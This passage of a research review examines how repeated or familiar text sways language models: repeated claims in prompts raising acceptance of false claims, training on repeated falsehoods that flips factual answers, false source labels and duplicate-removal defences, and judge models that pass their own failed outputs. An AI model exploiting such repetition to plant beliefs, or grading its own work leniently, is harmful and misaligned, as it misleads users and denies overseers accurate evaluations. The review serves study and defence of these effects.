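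As an invented and much simplified example, suppose the question has a score of 4, each copy of a claim has a score of 1, and attention weight is proportional to score. Together, N copies then receive N / (N + 4) of the weight, which is 20% for one copy, 56% for five, 83% for twenty and 96% for a hundred. The share keeps growing, but each extra copy adds less.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, proved a more general result for models with a common design. Under idealised assumptions, including an unlimited context window, the model's internal state approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, and so do its next-token probabilities. To determine whether repetition can change an answer, they compared the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities:

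g = logit of the repeated answer − logit of the original answer

The odds of the repeated answer against the other answer are e to the power g, so the model gives the repeated answer the higher probability when g is above zero. If g starts at −3 and approaches −1 as the copies accumulate, those odds rise from about 1:20 to about 1:2.7, but the other answer remains more probable however many copies the prompt contains. If g approached +1 instead, the repeated answer would eventually become the more probable one.

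Hu and colleagues tested six models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, using up to 1,000 copies of an assertion. Some answers changed almost immediately, some changed only after many copies, and some never did. Their estimate of the limit predicted with an average accuracy of 80% to 86% whether the preferred answer would change. The accuracy depended on the number of copies and on whether the original and repeated answers were correct.

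Hu and colleagues conclude that repetition does not work as accumulating evidence. Levelling off does not establish this on its own, because a careful reasoner's confidence would also level off if they suspected copying. In the earlier example, the correct probability after three reports that might all be copies was 0.26. With ten such reports it falls back to 0.21, the value after a single report, because ten independent sources would hardly ever all agree. A better argument for their conclusion is that the later copies in these prompts were word-for-word repeats, which add no evidence.

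### Where the model has to answer

A rise followed by a fall can also occur when the repeated text makes no claim. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated single nouns up to 30 times and measured the probability that the model would produce the word again. In the three models tested immediately after the repeated block, this probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a phrase such as "The word I keep thinking about is" followed the block, the probability usually rose to an early peak and then fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the average fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30.

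Wang reports a decline in all 13 models given the second test. The main statistic is the drop from a word's highest probability to its probability after 30 copies, as a fraction of the highest. This can never be negative, so a positive average is weak evidence of a decline. The average curves are more convincing, and in 12 of the 13 models they peaked before 30 copies.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the share of attention on the repeated block grew from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with 30, while the probability of the word fell. So more attention to a repeated text does not always make a model more likely to produce it.

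Wang studied single words in small models, so the same curve may not appear for full claims. Still, truth ratings usually come after a new instruction rather than directly after the repeated text, which makes them more like Wang's second test. Five copies could raise a rating that thirty copies would lower, and an experiment with only one repetition count would not show this.

The choice of measure also matters. In the trivia experiment, the prompt contained the wrong answer, so a general tendency to repeat recent tokens could have made that answer more likely. Copying the claim can't by itself raise a truth rating, because the rating is a digit. It can't raise P(True) either, as long as the repeated text doesn't include the word "true".

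Repetition can also help a model process a prompt. A model reads each token using only the tokens before it, so it reads the start of a question without knowing the end. If the whole prompt appears twice, the model can use all of the first copy when it reads the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and never significantly reduced it. Some increase in confidence after repetition could therefore be justified. But better processing should help a model tell true statements from false ones, whereas the negative tilts in the news feed experiment imply that ratings moved closer together.

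### Context that does not repeat the claim

Text before a question can affect a model's truth judgments even if it never mentions the claim. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy, with or without a passage about unrelated everyday activities. They measured the probabilities of the two answer labels. Acceptance of the false claims rose in every model, and the increase ranged from about 4 to 27 percentage points across claims. The same passages had little average effect on acceptance of true statements, perhaps because the models already accepted those about 89% of the time.

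Comparing a prompt that repeats a claim with one that contains only the question could therefore exaggerate the effect of repetition. The truth-rating experiments control for this well, because the unseen statements follow the same earlier text as the repeated ones. Fastowski and Kasneci used a single unrelated statement as a control, and it reduced accuracy much less than a false statement about the topic did.

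Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues produced a result close to the mere exposure effect. The models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and the prompt included a review of features irrelevant to the choice, such as packaging. A favourable review of the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points and a critical one by 17, so mentioning the product mattered far more than what the review said about it.

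### Larger and newer models

The models in the truth-rating experiments are small or old compared with those in wide use in December 2026. GPT-3 is from an earlier generation, which shows in its average truth rating of 6 out of 6 for "Spiders have exactly six legs". The three open models in the news feed experiment have between 4 and 8 billion weights, and GPT-5-nano is one of the smaller GPT-5 models. No published experiment appears to have measured how repetition affects truth ratings in the largest current models.

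The closest evidence from newer models concerns decisions. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7 a set of 24 workplace choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about 50% of the time without extra text, and less than 1% of the time after reading an account of things going wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's rate shifted by about 40 percentage points in either direction, depending on whether the account was negative or positive. The result shows that newer models can be very sensitive to what they have just read, but it does not test repetition, because the models may have treated the accounts as relevant experience. Qwen3 32B, the one model tested with and without reasoning, reacted more strongly to positive accounts when it reasoned before answering.

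Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied how stated beliefs change as a conversation or reading task gets longer. Bouleimen and colleagues report that this study found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion supplies arguments as well as repetition, so this doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-5-nano's truth ratings stayed the same when a claim was repeated without arguments.

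GPT-5-nano's result may also be partly due to the choice of statements. Many were easy for a modern model, such as the statement that an isosceles triangle has two equal sides, and repetition is unlikely to change a model's rating of a statement it can already classify correctly. A fairer test of a capable model would use invented claims that could not have been in its training data.

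## Whether models tell copies from independent reports

A copy of a report makes a claim more familiar but adds almost no evidence. A model that treats repetition as evidence should therefore respond much more to independent reports than to copies, while one that relies on familiarity should respond to copies at least as strongly as to independent reports. People do some of both, since they can discount obvious copies but became more confident when given overlapping test scores in the experiment on the illusion of validity.

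### Two accounts, or one account twice

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model chose between the two dates by answering "A" or "B". The sources were fictional too, so the models had no prior knowledge of the facts or the sources' reputations. The study measured token-probability confidence from the probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the tables.

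The researchers first measured which kinds of source the models favoured:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above both named individuals and social media users. The evidence view predicts something like this ranking. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested reliability more directly and found that models followed the same false claim more often when the prompt said its source had been more accurate in the past.

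Repetition overrode these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways, and compared each with the case of one table per side:

| Social media side | Accounts named | Times the table appears | Average shift towards social media (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts, one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
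| One account, the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

A model that counted sources would respond to a second account even if the two accounts shared a single copy of the table, and would ignore a second copy posted by the same account. The 13 models instead responded mainly to repeated text. Adding an account without repeating the text moved them by about 6 points, and they still favoured the government. Repeating the text without adding an account moved them by about 30 points, and all of them then favoured social media. Once the table appeared twice, crediting the second copy to a new account added less than 4 points. The models could not have produced this effect by copying the repeated date, because the answer was a letter.

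However, a second table is also a separate entry on the page, and separate entries affect a model's confidence even when no text is repeated. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small models 160 words of evidence from a single document, either as one record or split across four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the evidence raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the corresponding probability by 9 to 32 points.

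Splitting a passage doesn't make its content more familiar, so familiarity is a poor explanation for this result. The models may instead use the number of entries as a rough count of the evidence. That would also explain much of what Schuster and colleagues found, since the two settings with large shifts were the two with an extra table. Repeating the rows inside a single table would help separate the two explanations.

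### Accepting copied news reports

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used a task closer to fact-checking. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Each claim came with one or more single-sentence reports, each under the name of an invented news outlet. The model then answered "True" or "False". Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they had little besides the reports to judge by.

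The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted. The copies came from different outlets, and the note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
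| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on Llama and phi4. Of the 80 claims, 52 changed from rejected to accepted in Llama and 55 in phi4, and none changed the other way. Gemini Flash already accepted almost every claim with one report behind it, which left little room for an increase. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

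Gemini Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings but only 76% of those that came in three identical copies, as we would expect if it treated identical text as a sign of copying. Llama accepted 71% with identical copies and only 34% with different wordings. This looks more like familiarity, although the identical copies also matched the wording of the question, which may have made them easier to use. Other experiments on paraphrases also had conflicting results. Liu and colleagues describe one in which several paraphrases of the same argument outweighed distinct supporting documents, and another in which duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved models' answers while varied documents improved them a lot.

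Familiarity alone can't explain Llama's behaviour either. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. It accepted claims only when the copies carried different outlet names. For phi4, three copies from one outlet raised acceptance from 21% to 62%, and three copies from different outlets raised it to 90%, so both repetition and the number of outlets seem to matter.

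Llama 3.2 3B was also among the 13 models that favoured a table that one account had posted twice. The two results are compatible because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its true/false answer.

Acceptance also fell as the number of copies grew from three to ten, from 71% to 44% in Llama and from 90% to 50% in phi4. If fluency alone drove acceptance, more copies should not have lowered it. A careful reasoner might trust ten identical reports less than three, but should not have trusted three so much. Prompt length may explain Llama's fall, because its acceptance also dropped to 40% when Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. phi4 accepted 93% of the claims in that test, so length does not explain its fall. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies were cut off before a verdict and counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance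 only to 61%.

These percentages measure how often the models accepted claims, not how confident they said they were. Forcing a true/false verdict can also hide much of the effect of repetition. When "Unsure" was allowed as an answer, Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies, a much larger rise than in the true/false version. It accepted all of them after three differently worded reports. Gemini Pro therefore distinguishes copies from reworded reports, but it still gives copies considerable weight.

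### What a note about the source does

If a model weighs evidence well, a note that three copies share a source should reduce their effect to that of one report. The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. It had some effect on Gemini Flash with three copies and a strong effect with ten, where acceptance fell to 20%, compared with 93% for a single report.

Gemini Pro changed its answers the most and overcorrected. With the note, it rejected every claim, although it had accepted 64% based on one report. It rejected the true claims about invented people too. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources again. When "Unsure" was available, it chose that for every claim with the note, which is a much more reasonable response to a single unverified source.

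The overcorrection also occurred without the instruction to count the reports as one source. A plain table listing the same wire story as the origin of each report reduced acceptance to 1% in Gemini Pro, 42% in Llama and 49% in Gemini Flash. Llama and Gemini Flash thus responded more to the table than to the note. Falsely describing the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models.

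Gemini Pro and phi4 accepted identical reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News less often than identical reports from unknown outlets (50% and 55%). Three rival agencies are unlikely to publish the same sentence independently, so the models could be somewhat sensitive to copying. But these names had almost no effect on acceptance when the wording differed.

When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a claimed origin changes the weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin. Anyone able to add a false label of this kind could therefore make a model doubt accurate news.

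### Knowing that reports overlap and using it

The models in both of these studies are well behind the best current ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models and measured the probabilities they stated, which could be compared with an exact Bayesian answer. Each problem had a hidden yes/no fact and three reports from each of two sources, and every report was 65% accurate. Across the problems, reports from the same source ranged from fully independent to exact duplicates, and the prompt explained how they were related.

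Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly gave three exact duplicates the weight of one report. Over 2,976 problems covering all degrees of overlap, both models stated a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in all but one or two cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted the three duplicates like 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5 32B like 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B like 5.5. To see what this means, suppose the fact has a prior probability of 50% and only one source reports on it:

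- Correct weight: odds of 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86, or a probability of 65%.
- Haiku's weight: odds of 1.86^2.9 ≈ 6, or about 86%.
- Gemma's weight: odds of 1.86^5.5 ≈ 30, or about 97%.

One weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, mostly stayed close to the prior probability and gave the reports too little weight instead of overcounting them. Reasoning may matter as much as a model's size or age here, because Opus and Sol reasoned before answering and the other four models ran without a separate reasoning step.

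Opus and Sol show that a language model can discount copies almost perfectly. But the prompt contained every number needed for the calculation, so the task was closer to a probability exercise than to reading the news. In ordinary documents, a model has to detect the overlap between reports and then adjust for it.

A model may recognize that two reports come from the same study but still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical trials, which often produce several publications. In one example, GPT-5.5 saw the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, a later paper from the same trial, and a report from a separate trial. When asked which of the other two was independent of the main report, it chose correctly 10 times out of 10. But when it assessed the combined evidence in separate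 conversations, it marked the later paper as independent corroboration 5 times out of 5. The same happened with a drug for asthma and one for kidney disease.

The test covered only three sets of publications. Repeated calls show that GPT-5.5 is consistent on each set, but they don't show that the error is equally common elsewhere. Because a later paper can add real information, Krishna and colleagues counted only the false label of independence as an error, not a rise in the model's support for the claim. Still, the result shows that asking a model whether two reports share a source is a poor test of whether it will discount one of them. Access to the originals may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge model could see the original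 material.

### Instructing the model

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but it restored the original preference for the government source only in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion weights. Krishna and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.5 on two further medical topics. When they gave it study identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial, false claims of independence fell from 4 out of 5 to none on both topics, and it still credited the trials that were independent. Results in other models were mixed.

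An instruction can also make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct for exact copies but discards evidence when reports from the same source make separate errors. When the errors were fully independent, the instruction raised the average squared gap between the stated and correct probabilities from almost zero to 0.044 in Opus and Sol, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Both models followed the instruction perfectly, so the error came from the instruction itself.

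For Haiku, the instruction to ignore copies increased error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were duplicates. A milder note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm but usually helped little. Developers therefore need to know how a particular model handles copies before giving it the instruction to ignore them.

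### Training the model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and used its answers to prompts without repetition as the target. The trained model had to match these answers on the same prompts and on versions with one table repeated:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repeat, trained without repeat) + 0.8 × D(original without repeat, trained with repeat)

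D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the term weighted 0.8 penalises the model for responding to the repeat.

Training used newspapers and named individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government table competed with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

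The method worked on kinds of source that were absent from training, so the model did not just memorise which sources to trust. But it requires access to the weights, and Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model and one kind of question. It could also teach a model to ignore too much. If two witnesses independently reported the same date, their tables would be identical, and the model might wrongly discount the second.

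### Showing one report from each group of copies

A developer can instead remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. A program grouped the near-duplicates it found and passed only the earliest report in each group to the model judging the claims. The share of copied false claims that the model accepted fell from 56% to 35% for Llama, 57% to 33% for phi4, 75% to 65% for Gemini Flash and 63% to 47% for Gemini Pro. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

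Removing copies before the model reads them needs no retraining and helps even models that ignore notes about sources, but the program doesn't detect every copy. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that language models had reworded. Even with ten lightly edited reprints, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source.

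To catch rewrites, the researchers added a test that treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. The test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had rewritten and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, probably because journalists tend to add their own details.

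Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. Phi4's acceptance of false claims spread by rewrites fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter invented extra details. For exact or lightly edited copies it fell from 57% to 9%, but this overstates the detector's benefit because the same text detector had originally found those groups of copies.

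When copies were grouped, phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama accepted about 10 points fewer, because copies had also led it to accept true claims. Grouping independent reports by mistake would lower acceptance of true claims further, since Liu and colleagues found that merging separate sources greatly reduces their influence. In the news experiment, the detectors wrongly merged only 1.2% of the independent groups behind true claims.

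Removing copies can't help when one report is enough to convince the model, which is why Gemini Flash benefited least. It also fails when two outlets agree to publish the same falsehood in separately written articles. phi4 accepted 62% of these falsehoods when shown every report and 61% with copies removed.

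## Whether familiarity gained in training raises confidence

Repetition in the training text, unlike repetition in a prompt, can affect every later answer a model gives. A model might therefore be overconfident in a claim because the claim, or a name in it, appeared often in training, even if no user has repeated the claim to it.

The word "familiarity" covers three properties here. Frequency is how often a name or claim appeared in the training text. Predictability is how likely the model is to produce a given text, which researchers measure by perplexity. Recognition is whether the model identifies a text as its own writing. The three often occur together, but not always. Steven Spielberg's name appears frequently, but it is an unlikely answer to the question of who directed an obscure Hungarian documentary. Another model's essay may also be very predictable to a model that does not identify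 it as its own writing.

### Popular wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that errors were related to frequency in GPT-3.5 and five open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song, and in which city a basketball player was born. They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated frequency from Wikipedia using two measures. A name's popularity was the number of language editions that cover it. Co-occurrence was the number of articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as a film and a director.

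The pattern was clearest for birthplaces. When the open models were wrong, they named a city more popular than the true one 69% to 79% of the time. GPT-3.5's wrong cities had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces, and it named the same few cities repeatedly.

For films and songs, the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones in 44% to 64% of cases, close to an even split. The wrong directors that GPT-3.5 named were much less popular than the right ones, with a median popularity of 5 against 21. But it answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so its errors there are few and perhaps unusual. The claim that models err towards popular names therefore holds well for one of the three kinds of question and only loosely for the other two.

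Ni and colleagues then asked whether models are more confident in popular wrong answers. They defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. For wrong answers only, the table shows the partial rank correlation between confidence and each measure of frequency, given as a range across models. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities rise together when the other measures stay the same, on a scale from −1 to 1.

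| Question | Co-occurrence of subject and answer | Popularity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Song performers | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Birthplaces | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

For films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that often appear alongside the subject, such as a film's producer in place of its director. The answer's fame alone predicted confidence less consistently. For birthplaces, neither measure was closely related to confidence, even though popular errors were most common there. Greater size did not reduce the effect among the three Qwen2.5 models, since confidence correlated with co-occurrence about as strongly at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion.

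These are correlations, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, and token probability is a poor test of availability because it already reflects how readily a model produces an answer. Averaging over tokens may also inflate the measure for famous names. Once a model has written "Steven Spiel", the rest of the name is almost certain, which raises the average even if the first tokens had a very low probability.

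### Where frequency tracks truth

Relying on frequency is often sensible. Models were more likely to answer film and song questions correctly when the true pair co-occurred more often. Co-occurrence alone also separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with 88% accuracy for films and 87% for songs, compared with 82% and 81% for token probability. For birthplaces, co-occurrence was less accurate than token probability (62% against 69%), because few articles mention both a player and the player's home city.

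One reason for this success is that an article mentioning both a film and a director often states who directed the film, so counting such articles is close to looking up the answer.

If the Wikipedia counts are a fair guide to the training text, they also suggest that models gave co-occurrence too little weight. Among answers with similar token probabilities, the right ones usually had higher co-occurrence than the wrong ones. Ni and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right, using its token probability and the frequency measures. With the network's estimates, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

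Most of that improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence that was too high overall, not from frequency. The same network learned to do this from the token probability alone and reached an error of 0.052. But this rescaling did not improve its accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones, which stayed at 77.1%. Adding co-occurrence raised that accuracy to 82.6%.

A model can make a reasonable guess on the birthplace questions and still be overconfident. If it hasn't learned where a player was born, it should probably name a big city, because more players come from a big city than from any particular small town. Popularity then works as a rough base rate. But Llama 3 8B gave its birthplace answers an average probability of 0.60 and got only 13% of them right, and Qwen2 7B averaged 0.75 and got 10% right.

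### Changing how often a model sees a fact

To show that frequency causes a preference, researchers have to change the frequency themselves. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They further trained three existing models on texts about 50 pairs of invented people, changing only the last four blocks of each network. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth.

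Suppose that both people won the same prize and taught at the same university. The training text might mention the prize more often for the first person and the university more often for the second. A "dose" from 0 to 1 set the size of this imbalance. Both facts were true of both people, so the imbalance gave the model no good reason to favour either.

The researchers then compared two questions, one that used the first person's more frequent fact and one that used the second person's:

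margin = log-likelihood of the first name − log-likelihood of the second name

effect = margin with the first person's frequent fact − margin with the second person's frequent fact

They divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the name. The effect, averaged over three training runs, grew with the dose in every model:

| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 | Fitted slope |
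|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

At the full dose, switching from one question to the other changed the per-token likelihood ratio of the two names by a factor of about 1.76 (e^0.564) in Ministral, but only about 1.07 in Llama. The slopes also don't show that Qwen's preference grew fairly steadily with dose, while most of the growth in the other two models came at the highest doses.

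This is causal evidence that exposure in training shifts which answer a model favours, even when the extra exposure gives no information about which answer is right. But it concerns a preference between two names, and Tong and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were.

Such a preference is not an error by itself, because both names fit the fact in the question. It becomes an error when another detail in the question rules out the favoured name. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a question described a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.

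However, strong associations do not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In questions about real scientists, Tong and colleagues measured how much more often a model mentioned a keyword when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The average gap was 0.34 for questions the model got wrong and 0.32 for questions it got right. Whether the model answers correctly depends on whether the association agrees with the rest of the evidence in the question.

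### Training on repeated falsehoods

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) report the closest training equivalent of the illusory truth experiment. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Each fact had a plausible false alternative (Marseille instead of Paris), and the statements imitated news reports, encyclopaedias, forums, academic writing and social media. The researchers varied the share of false statements and kept the length of training the same.

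| Share of statements that were false | Share of responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of unclear responses barely changed, staying between a quarter and a third at most levels, so the falsehoods replaced right answers instead of making the models undecided. When true and false statements were equally common, the models gave the right answer at least about as often as the false one, so what they had learned earlier may still have influenced their answers.

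The full collection holds about 700 statements per fact, so even the 10% condition, where the figure was low, probably repeated each falsehood dozens of times. Repetition on that scale did little while true statements outnumbered false ones by nine to one. But false statements replace true ones as the percentage rises, so the design can't separate the effect of repeating the falsehood more often from the effect of repeating the truth less often.

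In a 2025 conference abstract for the same *Layer of Truth* project, the researchers wrote that factual beliefs flip after minimal exposure to falsehoods. That fits a later result in which, with only false statements in the training text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens, a tiny amount compared with the original training. The claim fits the 10% condition less well. A model's preference for the true answer would stay stable for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly, whereas people's truth ratings tend to climb with each repetition.

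Concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though the models must have seen the common facts many times.

Churina and colleagues also compared the scores for the true and false answers at each layer of the network and found that the false answer came to score higher mainly in the last layers. Replacing a retrained model's activations with those of the original model restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This method could therefore recover much of the original knowledge, but it requires the original model.

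The experiment shows that repeated falsehoods in training can change a model's answers, but not that the model has an illusory truth effect like the human one. Training directly rewarded the models for predicting "Marseille", whereas nobody rewards participants for rating a repeated statement as true. A model that treated its training text as evidence would also change its answers if every new document contradicted what it had learned. The results are compatible with both explanations. They include answers and preferences between answers, but no stated confidence.

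False training text may also affect more than the claims it contains. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which training on false text made it harder to use a model's internal activations to distinguish true statements in general from false ones.

### Whether judge models favour predictable text

Much of the evidence on predictability comes from models used as judges. Developers often ask one model to choose the better of two responses, and many judge models favour responses they wrote themselves.

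Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this against human choices in a collection of 33,000 chatbot conversations. Their score compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = agreement when people preferred the judge's response − agreement when people preferred the other response

GPT-4 was not told which of the two responses it had written. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, a bias of 0.52.

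Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Most judges favoured the response with lower perplexity, and more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges also treated their own responses much like those of other models. On this account, their apparent self-preference is a preference for predictable text.

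That would be good support for the fluency view, but two of the six models in the main comparison, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, did not fit the pattern. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the judge with the strongest bias.

Later work found that predictability explains much, but not all, of judges' preference for responses from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared responses by models from all four. No judge saw its own responses, but some came from other models in its family. Judges supported their own family's responses 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did. Those responses were also far more predictable to them, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' responses.

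Awuni and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a judge's support for a response changes when the response comes from its own family, accounting for other influences including response quality and length. They estimated that the odds of support were about 1.35 times as high for a response from the judge's own family. When they added predictability to the regression, the estimate fell to about 1.12 times (from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds), which was still statistically significant.

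Awuni and colleagues caution against concluding that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Whatever makes a response predictable to a judge, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, might also make the judge rate it highly. The remaining effect is uncertain too, because they measured predictability from only the first 400 characters of each response. They suggest testing the causal claim directly by changing how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

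Predictability also only partly explains why judge models prefer answers in some languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judge models two answers to an exam question in different languages and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. The researchers looked more closely at one multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B, and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preference and the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

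The judge still favoured some languages over others when perplexity was equal. The difference was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. However, the measurements are noisy because Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite the exam answers in the judge's usual style before they calculated perplexity. This noise would make predictability look less important than it is.

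### Whether judges recognise their own text

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared predictability with recognition. Their judges decided whether an output met a specific requirement, such as passing a test of computer code or containing no commas. A program could check these requirements, so there was no doubt about which verdicts were wrong. For a third set of tasks, medical conversations, the majority verdict of five judge models served as the reference. The main measure was:

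self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on the coding tasks but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain some of this gap, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the researchers grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge.

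They could calculate perplexity only for the nine open-weight judges. For these, they took the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable and checked whether self-preference disappeared. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split its own outputs by the reply:

| Task | Ratio among the most predictable outputs | Ratio for own outputs it recognised | Ratio for own outputs it didn't recognise |
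|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

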